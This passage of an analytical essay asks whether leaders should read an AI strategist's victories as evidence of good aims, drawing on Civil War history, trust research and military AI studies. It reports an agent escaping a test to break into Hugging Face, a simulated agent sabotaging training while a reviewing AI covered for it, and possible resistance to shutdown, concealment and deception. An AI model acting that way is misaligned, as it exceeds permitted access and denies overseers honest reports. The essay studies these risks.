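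Sherman wrote that letter after several victories, to a friend who had just risen to high command, so success may also have improved his memory of Grant's character. But he had defended Grant long before Vicksburg. After the battle of Shiloh in April 1862, critics claimed that the enemy had caught the army asleep and that Grant had been drunk. In *Memoirs of General Sherman, Vol. I., Part 2*, Sherman recounts answering one of them in a Cincinnati newspaper that June. He also had his own reputation to protect, because the critic had attacked Grant's subordinates too.

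Sherman did not trust every commander who got good results. John McClernand, another corps commander, performed solidly in the Vicksburg campaign and at least as well as his peers in the assaults on the city. According to Emerging Civil War, this did not improve Sherman's opinion of him. Sherman thought he was vain and a hypocrite.

### What stood behind an officer's good faith

Sherman could judge Grant's loyalty by more than his victories. Grant had sworn an officer's oath, answered to military law, shared the dangers of battle and had a career to lose, and Sherman had known him for some time. An AI strategist has substitutes for only some of these reasons for trust.

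For an AI system, the nearest thing to a commander's oath is training. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, compares alignment, in a limited sense, to moral formation, since both are meant to produce a disposition to behave acceptably. Training may do this more reliably than a ceremony, and developers can test the outcome. But it can also leave a system with aims its developers did not intend. And others can hold a person to account for breaking an oath, whereas a language model can produce the words of any oath without risking anything.

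Military law is harder to replace for AI. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reviews research on accountability among people and finds that its main purpose appears to be making subordinates act as their superiors wish. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, stresses that an officer knows before acting that misconduct could end in punishment. Engineers can retrain or shut down an AI system after it misbehaves, but a system with no stake in its own future has no reason to be deterred by that prospect.

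DeBardeleben's example is a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test of its hacking skills and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, apparently still looking for solutions to the test. An officer who broke into an ally's depot to win an exercise would risk a court-martial, but the agent risked nothing, and the consequences fell on people and companies.

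DeBardeleben partly agrees with the objection that an AI system, like an autopilot, need not fear punishment if its manufacturer and operator are held legally responsible. But liability affects an AI system only through what those organizations do in advance, such as restricting its permissions or requiring a separate review. If they take no such precautions, liability determines who must pay damages after a disaster but does nothing to prevent it.

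The threat to an officer's career was real at Vicksburg. In June 1863 McClernand published an order congratulating his own corps, in breach of War Department rules, and Grant relieved him of command at once. But this threat is only a limited reason to trust a commander. In May an officer had brought Grant a letter from Henry Halleck, the general-in-chief, ordering him to turn back and join another army. Grant said that the order came too late and that Halleck would not give it if he knew the situation, then rode off to join a charge. This looked like good judgement because Grant won, but it might have looked like insubordination if he had lost.

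An AI strategist has no career to protect, and giving it a similar stake in its own future could backfire. A system that wanted to keep its position might behave well to avoid losing it, but it might also, as DeBardeleben warns, resist shutdown or conceal its defects. It would then resemble the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth while his influence is worth preserving. Many current systems have no lasting stake in their own future, since each call to a language model often starts afresh unless developers build in some continuity.

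AI advisers have no equivalent to the danger that Grant and Sherman shared. Grant visited Sherman at Shiloh during some of the hardest fighting, and both men were under fire on the hills above Vicksburg. An adviser who may die if the plan fails has a reason to want it to succeed, and usually some feeling for the others who may die. The company behind an AI strategist could lose its contract after a defeat, but is less likely to lose it after a victory in which more people died than necessary.

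Personal acquaintance let Sherman see Grant in different circumstances, including times when Grant's reputation was suffering. An audit can partly substitute for acquaintance when the strategist is an AI, and armies audited people too. Charles Dana, whom Grant describes as an officer of the War Department, visited the camp near Vicksburg in April 1863. On April 10, Sherman wrote to Senator John Sherman that he had spent a few hours with Dana going over many of the past year's events, using his maps and records. Software auditors can go further by examining a system's logs and running it on new cases.

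However, they need to be independent of what they audit. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. A second AI reviewed the agent's actions and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

### Why one success proves more than one honest act

People treat evidence of skill and evidence of character differently. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that this comes from beliefs about how skilled, unskilled, honest and dishonest people can behave. A skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but an unskilled person can only perform badly. One great success is therefore strong evidence of skill, while one failure proves little. People believe the reverse about honesty, that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, while a dishonest one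 will cheat or behave well depending on the incentives and who is watching. One theft is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, but one honest act proves little.

These beliefs roughly match the likelihood ratios for an adviser's skill and aims, though a single success in war is less conclusive than the theory implies. Grant's force of under 43,000 beat an enemy with more than 60,000 men in the area, and he admitted he was fortunate to meet them in separate groups.

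Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested a related prediction about failures. If people treat a failure of competence as a lapse but a failure of integrity as proof of bad character, an apology should restore trust more easily after the first. They showed 200 students a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior accounting job. In every version, the recruiter had heard that she had understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and promised it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

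A separate pilot study with 71 students measured opinions of her just before and just after the accusation. All ratings are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Accusation | Quality rated | Before accusation | After accusation | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Competence | 5.64 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 4.46 |
| Did it on purpose | Integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |

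Each accusation lowered the rating of the quality it concerned by almost the same amount, about three points. After an apology, her competence rating regained nearly two-thirds of its loss, but her integrity rating regained only a fifth. These fractions are rough because different students gave the ratings before and after her reply.

When the job candidate was accused of deliberate fraud, denial worked much better than apology. Students were also more willing to hire her if she apologized for ignorance or denied fraud than if she denied ignorance or apologized for fraud. Her reply made little difference to ratings of her competence, so the evidence for the theory comes mainly from ratings of integrity. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, explained in Washington University in St. Louis' *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give more weight to the bad act than to any later show of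 repentance.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether she was guilty. When the ruling confirmed deliberate fraud, they rated her integrity at 2.63 if she had apologized and 2.72 if she had falsely denied it. When it confirmed that she had made an error out of ignorance, and she had apologized, they rated her integrity at 4.60. The tax return was the same in every case, so the ratings depended on whether students attributed it to her knowledge or her motives.

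Neither experiment tested how people react to a long run of good conduct. By Reeder and Brewer's reasoning, such a run should be weak evidence of honesty if a dishonest adviser would also have behaved well. Yet a leader may find it very persuasive. The pilot study suggests one reason, since students rated a stranger's integrity above 5 out of 7 before they heard anything against her. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people assume that trust is warranted until they see evidence to the contrary. A leader who makes this assumption about an AI strategist will find no such evidence in 200 successful plans, and can easily come to think that the plans have confirmed the assumption.

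A mistake about integrity can also spread to more areas than a mistake about skill. Connelly, Crook and colleagues (2015) note in *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* that people tend to apply their judgement of a partner's integrity across areas, but limit their judgement of its competence to the area they have seen. A leader might therefore doubt whether a system that schedules supplies well can plan a campaign, yet assume it would be honest in both tasks.

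A single betrayal usually corrects such an assumption about a person, but it might not with software, because users can explain almost anything a machine does wrong as a malfunction. If an AI strategist hides a plan's main weakness, its vendor can call this a bug and promise a fix. This is an apology for incompetence, the kind that worked best in the experiments. The vendor may be right, but a leader who accepts this explanation every time will never count a failure as evidence about the system's aims.

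### When good service is evidence of good faith

It is often reasonable to infer an officer's good faith from good service. An army selects and trains its officers, watches them for years and removes some of those who prove unreliable, so a senior officer is probably loyal even before anyone considers the latest victory. A disloyal one would have had to escape detection through many postings, under threat of severe punishment. Commanders also can't investigate everyone's motives before every order.

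Connelly and colleagues pooled 150 samples covering 37,366 relationships between organizations. Trust in a partner's integrity was about ten times as effective as trust in its competence at reducing the costs of running the relationship, such as monitoring the work and settling disputes. Firms that trusted a partner's integrity also spent less on the initial contract, while firms that trusted its competence spent more. A leader who followed the same pattern with an AI strategist would treat an excellent record as a reason to write more careful terms before expanding its role.

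Service is also better evidence of people's motives than of an AI's, because people give something up to serve. The best example from Vicksburg is Sherman's conduct, which gave Grant much better evidence of Sherman's motives than a victory could. Sherman objected in private, put his objections in a letter to Grant's chief aide, and then worked as hard as if the plan had been his own. Afterwards he told visiting politicians that he had opposed the campaign and that Grant deserved all the credit. Grant doubted that anyone would otherwise have heard of Sherman's opposition. A self-serving subordinate would have been much less likely to do any of this. An AI strategist gives up nothing by producing a fine plan in under a minute.

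Leaders could reasonably infer good aims from an AI strategist's record if they had grounds similar to those they have for trusting proven commanders. They would need a sound reason to expect good aims from the start. Testers independent of the vendor could provide one by rejecting systems that give bad advice when interests conflict, as long as the systems couldn't recognise the tests. States would also need to know how often systems with long, clean records later turned out to have the wrong aims. Armies have centuries of experience with officers to help them judge this, but no comparable experience with AI.

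Misconduct would also have to be likely to come to light, and someone who could have prevented it would have to face consequences. The system has no career to lose, so those consequences have to fall on its maker or the ministry using it, and their responsibility has to take effect before the system acts. DeBardeleben would base the amount of trust on what a system can change and how hard the change would be to undo. On that view, a leader could reasonably give a good record a lot of weight when the system drafts supply schedules that officers can correct, but very little when it can start an operation that nobody can call back.

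The record would have to belong to the system now in use. After a major retraining, the system would be something like a new officer from the same academy, who deserves some credit for the academy's reputation but none for a predecessor's victories. The record would also have to include service like Sherman's, such as reporting a flaw in the system's own plan after the staff had praised it.

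## What military officers trust in AI

Most of an officer's reasons for trusting a colleague who has served well do not apply to software. Researchers have begun to ask officers and cadets about AI, who say fairly consistently that they want it to be accurate, to spare civilians and to stay under human control. Researchers have hardly asked them what they think an AI system is trying to achieve. None of these studies tested whether leaders take an AI system's success as evidence that it is benevolent.

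Part of the reason is how armed forces define trust. The military currently understands trust in AI largely as reliability, according to Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*. A system is reliable if tests show that it gives accurate, repeatable results in the conditions it was built for. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, thinks this standard suits software that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can check the answer and retrain the model if it is wrong. It suits planning software less well, because the best available plan may still fail and a successful one may rest on a spurious correlation. A plan could also be well reasoned but serve the wrong goal. Pfaff touches on this only when calling for feedback that keeps a machine's output in line with the mission.

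### What senior officers want from military AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, in which people rate a series of invented profiles whose features vary at random. Because each feature varies independently of the others, the researcher can estimate its separate effect on the rating.

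The officers imagined a large war between US Army forces and an equally strong adversary, in which the US forces adopted a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer read nine scenarios that varied nine attributes of the technology, its results and its oversight. They rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Comparison | Change in trust |
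|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number rather than 0–2 | −.31 |
| Precision | Maximum rather than moderate | +.11 |
| Regulation | International rather than none | +.09 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous rather than shared control | −.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection rather than strikes | +.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High rather than medium | +.05 |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No reliable effect |
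| Other countries using it | Adversaries, allies or partners | No reliable effect |

Officers' trust averaged .70 for AI with maximum precision and .59 for AI with moderate precision, a gap of a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. They trusted AI that shared control with a human (.68) more than fully autonomous AI (.59), but they also trusted AI less when a person operated it manually. Trust was about the same under international regulation (.67) and American regulation (.66). It was lower (.58) when the technology saved the fewest American soldiers.

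Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because Lushenko varied deaths from almost none to a very large number but mission contribution only from low to high. Still, officers trusted AI less once it caused more than about 20 civilian deaths, however much it contributed to the mission. One officer would accept civilian casualties only if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. An AI strategist whose plans visibly killed many civilians would probably lose these officers' trust even if it kept winning.

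Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected, and deliberately leaves out perceptions of legitimacy and rightful conduct. The officers may have used the word more broadly when they filled in the scale, and the effect of regulation suggests that some did. Rules and outside supervision are reasons for confidence beyond a record of accuracy, and they are the closest thing to integrity in the experiment.

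None of the attributes in Lushenko's experiment described the system's goal. A system that ranks plans by how readily commanders will approve them could have the same precision, human control and contribution to the mission as one that serves the state, and the officers would have read identical profiles of the two. The experiment therefore shows that good results raise trust, but not whether officers mistake competence for benevolence, because good results would raise trust either way.

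One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Good performance would not remove this officer's doubt, which may be about the AI's aims but could just as easily be about rare errors or accountability.

The technology in the scenarios also carried out tasks, such as strikes, intelligence collection and relaying communications, rather than giving advice. Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes to such tools carry over to the strategic decisions in the paper's title. This is plausible for trust in the technology's accuracy but less so for trust in its aims, because a commander can see what a communications relay is for, whereas a recommended strategy involves many choices about what is worth losing.

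### How cadets and soldiers respond to AI advice

People do not always act as they say they would in a survey. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports how 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point responded to advice in May 2025. It compares them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who did the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

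Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still being tested.

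Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias, which meant switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, and algorithm aversion, which meant not switching to it when it was right. They counted these mistakes only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
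| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI, attitudes toward it, skill in the practice rounds, age and sex.

The similar figures for rejecting good advice probably overstate aversion. About half of the advice was correct, so a rate of 44 percent across all rounds means participants failed to switch in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, they must have already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

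Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew trusted their own judgement instead.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told that it was still undergoing tests (4.6 percent). Whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. The public in this sample hardly responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as good calibration, which is fair when the only doubt is whether an adviser can recognise an aircraft. If cadets responded in the same way to an AI strategist, they would be more willing to follow it after a vendor said it had passed extensive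 planning tests, although such tests might reveal nothing about its aims.

One survey question, whether participants found AI "sinister", came close to asking about its motives. Kahn and colleagues subtracted the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed, which gave −32.8 for cadets and 6.9 for the public. Cadets still worried more than the public about the dangers of AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than humans, so their caution seems to be about AI making mistakes rather than having bad intentions.

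That is a sensible attitude to most software, but it could leave a leader vulnerable. A leader who doubts only whether an AI strategist is correct will have no doubts left once it has been right for long enough. A system can have the wrong aims without being sinister, but the cadets were asked only about sinister motives.

The experiment doesn't establish why cadets did better. They knew more about AI, had chosen a military career and took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues think training helped but say they cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of training in the average military today (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

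Serving personnel in Israel showed even more caution about AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a close replica of an AI system that the military uses in targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence that they were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

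Both this group and Lushenko's became warier as the harm to civilians grew. But whether people follow or refuse a machine's advice doesn't necessarily show how they judge its motives. A soldier may reject a recommended strike because the data could be wrong, because a human should answer for the deaths, or because the system seems to care too little about civilians. Explanations might address the first worry without affecting the third.

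### The missing test of leaders

Myers and Everett found that members of the public infer some moral motivation from an AI's intelligence. The military studies have not tested whether officers or political leaders infer it from an AI strategist's victories. Lushenko recorded one overall rating of trust, while the West Point experiment recorded mainly whether people changed their answers. Either measure could rise after a run of successes without showing what people had come to believe about the system's aims.

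Researchers could measure belief in an AI's competence separately from belief in its benevolence. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, did something similar in three survey experiments with the American public. They varied how much autonomy a military system had, and distinguished trust in its reliability from interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. To test leaders, researchers could show experienced commanders the same AI strategist with either a good or a mediocre record, then ask separately how well it plans and whose interests it would serve if interests conflicted.

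### Character as a set of benchmark scores

At least one officer has proposed that the military assess an AI's character as well as its competence. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the US Air Force's Air University, Perry (2026) suggests evaluating large language models somewhat as commanders evaluate junior lieutenants. The framework covers character (machine ethics, fairness and safety), competence (truthfulness, robustness and privacy) and control (transparency and accountability).

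Perry weighted each benchmark in these categories by its importance in war. Factual knowledge and resistance to misleading prompts received the highest weight, 1.5. A test of explicit ethical reasoning received 1.4, and avoiding toxic language 1.0. Privacy received only 0.8 because, Perry reasoned, secure networks already protect military data. Perry gave safety a limited role because many civilian safeguards would block legitimate military questions, such as how to dispose of a bomb.

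The data came from TrustLLM, a 2024 set of benchmarks covering models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since overtaken. Perry compared the models' rankings, giving more attention to the heavily weighted tests, rather than multiplying scores by weights, because the benchmarks used scales too different to combine. Models from OpenAI and Meta did best overall. A Mistral model came second on internal knowledge but did poorly on almost everything else.

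Perry concludes that a very capable model can still be "ethically adrift". But in the same paper, the models with the best factual accuracy and stability also tended to do well in the other categories. Accuracy and stability were therefore some guide to a model's character scores in this group, though not a dependable one.

Benchmarks for character measure only part of it. In the ETHICS dataset, a model reads short scenarios and judges whether an action is wrong. Other tests check whether it repeats stereotypes or can be tricked into giving harmful answers. A bad score is useful, because a model that approves of harming civilians for propaganda should not be planning operations. But even a good score is mostly evidence of moral competence and acceptable behaviour in the situations tested. It doesn't show which considerations the model will favour when it ranks war plans, or whether it would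 recommend a plan that reduced its own role.

Perry acknowledges that the datasets reflect general moral intuitions more than the principles that govern American military conduct, and says it is wrong to think of a language model as having character in the traditional sense.

One of the more relevant tests, listed under competence, is for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perry's table of results puts it under truthfulness, with a weight of 1.1, but in the 1995 model of trust it would belong at least partly with integrity. A commander who favours a bold attack needs to know whether the system would still report the plan's weakness. A sycophantic system may look highly competent until the commander is badly wrong.

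The third part of the framework, control, has no scores because Perry found no suitable measures of transparency or accountability. The paper proposes two measures and recommends relying on human judgement until someone develops them. For combat, Perry doubts that commanders should wait for a model's explanation, and writes that trust should be "earned through performance, not perfect introspection". A commander who adopted this approach in a hurry would therefore rely on the model's past performance.

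### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials can judge a supplier's commitments separately from its product's performance, as the Pentagon did publicly in 2026. It had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in connection with military operations since 2024, according to an April court order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and months of negotiation failed.

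On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth argued the restrictions could compromise military operations. Trump and Hegseth also accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic denied this. It said AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also said the government was retaliating against it for its views on AI safety.

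As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts. They reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

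On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

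The dispute began over what Anthropic would allow, not over a failure by Claude. Two years of using Claude had not settled whether the Pentagon could accept Anthropic's principles, which Mayer and colleagues would call a question of integrity.

Ability and commitment were hard to separate even here. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges at a hearing in May suggested that both the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify the designation. To a commander in the middle of an operation, a model that stops working because its maker forbids a use looks much like one that breaks down.

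Anthropic had also stated its restrictions openly, so officials could easily see the conflict. Their decision concerned the company rather than any aims the model might have. If an AI strategist had a hidden preference among plans, officials would get no such warning, and a good record would make them less likely to check for one.

### Rank, speed, rivalry and respected peers

Officers work under pressures that few survey participants feel, and some may strengthen trust based on results. The best evidence is about the effect of consistently good results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors by following automation when it had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy had varied. Pfaff draws on a similar argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because frequent failures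 keep people alert. The review was not about military planning, but there is no obvious reason why commanders would be immune.

Speed could make this worse. In the war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that such systems affect how people respond to targeting recommendations as well as how many targets a force can attack. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that commanders have less room to deliberate when they come to associate success with speed and scale. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* adds that a human check late in the process becomes less reliable as time runs short.

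None of these arguments measures trust. A further conjecture is that speed would lead commanders to extend their trust in a system's skill to its motives. A commander with two minutes to decide can't ask why the system recommended one plan over another, but can easily remember that its last ten plans worked.

Rank probably affects reliance on AI more directly than it affects trust. Subordinates may have to use a system because a superior has adopted it, whatever they think of it. Kahn and colleagues warn that personnel could be under standing instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They also think that early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets from a system called Lavender were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

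Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the US Air Force is also trying to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents through new doctrine, training and permissions. Perry notes that rank and culture often suppress dissent in planning sessions. Officers would probably also hesitate to question the aims of a system their general had praised, though no one has tested this in the military. If they did hesitate, the general would hear mostly about the system's successes.

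Rivalry is the only pressure Lushenko tested, and it had no reliable effect on trust. Officers trusted the technology about equally whether China, Russia, an ally or a partner also used it. A few said that an adversary's use made them less confident, since China might have developed countermeasures. But the experiment varied only who else had the technology. It did not test the situation that worries Hill and Blair, in which officers are losing a war to an enemy that plans faster. A leader in that situation might hand authority to the system out of fear, without trusting it any more than before. The leader might later come to believe the system has good intentions, perhaps to feel easier about the decision, but that is a guess.

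The example of respected peers may matter more. Lushenko cites research suggesting that people sometimes trust AI by proxy, after watching how others use it, and expects the wish to fit in to be powerful in the military. The officers' experiment did not test either idea. If a commander adopts an AI strategist because an admired colleague trusts it, the colleague's opinion may seem like a second piece of evidence. It adds little if the colleague formed it by watching the same victories, because five commanders impressed by the same record know no more about the system's aims than one would.

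## What trust calibration measures and what improves it

A commander who trusts an AI strategist because it keeps winning, or because a respected colleague trusts it, may trust it too much. Engineers and psychologists have studied this problem for decades as trust calibration, testing ways to help people rely on a system as much as they should. Most of their experiments use quiz questions, medical cases or simple visual tasks, because the researchers need to know the right answers. This limits how much the methods can help people judge an AI's motives.

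### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. If an AI strategist's supply plans work nine times in ten and an officer expects that success rate, the officer's trust is well calibrated. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads people to use the system where they shouldn't. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of those capabilities and leads people to turn down useful help. Their examples include pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

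People who readily trust machines do not necessarily overtrust them. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. They cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others caught 18.7 percent.

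Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three planning systems produce workable plans 50, 75 and 95 percent of the time, and an officer expects 70, 73 and 76 percent. The officer's trust is about right on average, but its resolution is poor, because large differences between the systems produce only small differences in trust.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. An officer whose trust has high functional specificity might trust an AI strategist to route convoys but not to predict how an enemy government will react. If that trust also had high temporal specificity, the officer would trust the routes less while signal jamming blocked the system's data, and more once the data returned.

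Lee and See use specificity to describe trust in a system's functions and modes, which an officer can watch succeed or fail. The term applies only loosely to a leader who extends trust in an AI strategist's planning to its motives. That trust has spread beyond the part of the system that earned it, but nobody can watch a motive succeed or fail.

### How experiments score reliance

How much people say they trust a system is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. The paper reviews 22 studies that scored people's decisions against correct answers. In 20 of them, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers.

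This design allows researchers to calculate two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which in words are:

*relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice*

*relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice*

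Both rates leave out decisions in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. Someone who already had the right answer and received it as advice has not shown that they can tell good advice from bad. The same problem affected the West Point figures on rejecting good advice.

Suppose an officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an adviser that is right 80 times. The officer alone would be right 60 times, and the two make their mistakes independently. The table compares an officer who always follows the adviser with one who makes the right choice in three-quarters of the cases where they disagree with the adviser.

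| First answers | Decisions | Right in the end if the officer always follows | Right in the end if the officer discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Only the adviser right | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Only the officer right | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All decisions | 100 | 80 | 81 |
| Relative AI reliance | | 32/32 = 100% | 24/32 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | | 0/12 = 0% | 9/12 = 75% |

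The two officers have nearly the same final accuracy, although one accepts every mistake the adviser makes and the other catches most of the mistakes they could have caught. The officer who always follows the adviser may even know that it is right 80 percent of the time. That officer's trust is well calibrated overall, but they still can't tell which 20 recommendations to reject.

Discrimination becomes harder to reward as the adviser improves. If the adviser were right 95 times, an officer who always followed it would also be right 95 times, while the discriminating officer, with the same two rates, would be right about 88 times. An armed force that judged officers only by final accuracy would in effect teach them to stop checking a very accurate AI strategist, and would lose whatever protection the checks gave against a rare but disastrous plan.

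### Stating how accurate the system is

The simplest way to improve calibration is to tell people how often the system is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then read its explanation. The researchers told them the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past. Participants were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after reading the explanation.

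If the AI performed as well as its stated record, participants could have reached about 76 percent accuracy by always following it. They trusted it too little even though they were shown that record. However, the reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, and there was no comparison group that wasn't shown the record, so the results can't show how much seeing it helped.

People do respond to errors they see for themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI to produce diagrams and made it fail 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time on either easier or harder tasks. Participants used the AI less when they saw more errors. To the researchers' surprise, errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

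Participants apparently paid more attention to how often the AI failed than to where it failed. That may be reasonable for diagrams, since current AI systems often fail at things people find easy. But a leader who only counted an AI strategist's failures would miss what they had in common, such as a tendency to understate losses among allied troops.

### Showing confidence case by case

A system could attach a confidence level to each recommendation, such as 90 percent for one plan and 55 percent for another. An officer could use these levels to decide which plan to doubt, but couldn't do so with only an overall accuracy figure. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's certainty significantly improved how well their reliance matched its correctness. But Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance. *Does Calibration Affect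 Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which confidence scores helped calibrate trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions.

Confidence scores help only if people know how they relate to accuracy, and AI systems are often overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 consecutive trials, the 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence in that choice. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

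The AI was right half the time in every version, but its reported confidence differed between versions: it was unbiased, too high, too low or reversed. In the reversed version, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
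| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for overconfidence almost completely. When the AI's confidence was too high, they at first accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers as right, but only 19 percent by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44 percent of participants still judged no more than 60 percent of cases correctly over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other groups.

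This is encouraging for systems with a steady bias, but less so for an adviser that sounds most certain when it is wrong, as a deceptive adviser might choose to. Participants also needed dozens of answers in quick succession to learn (the median participant finished in about nine minutes). A commander may wait months to find out whether a campaign plan was sound, and by then the vendor may have changed the model.

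### Explanations

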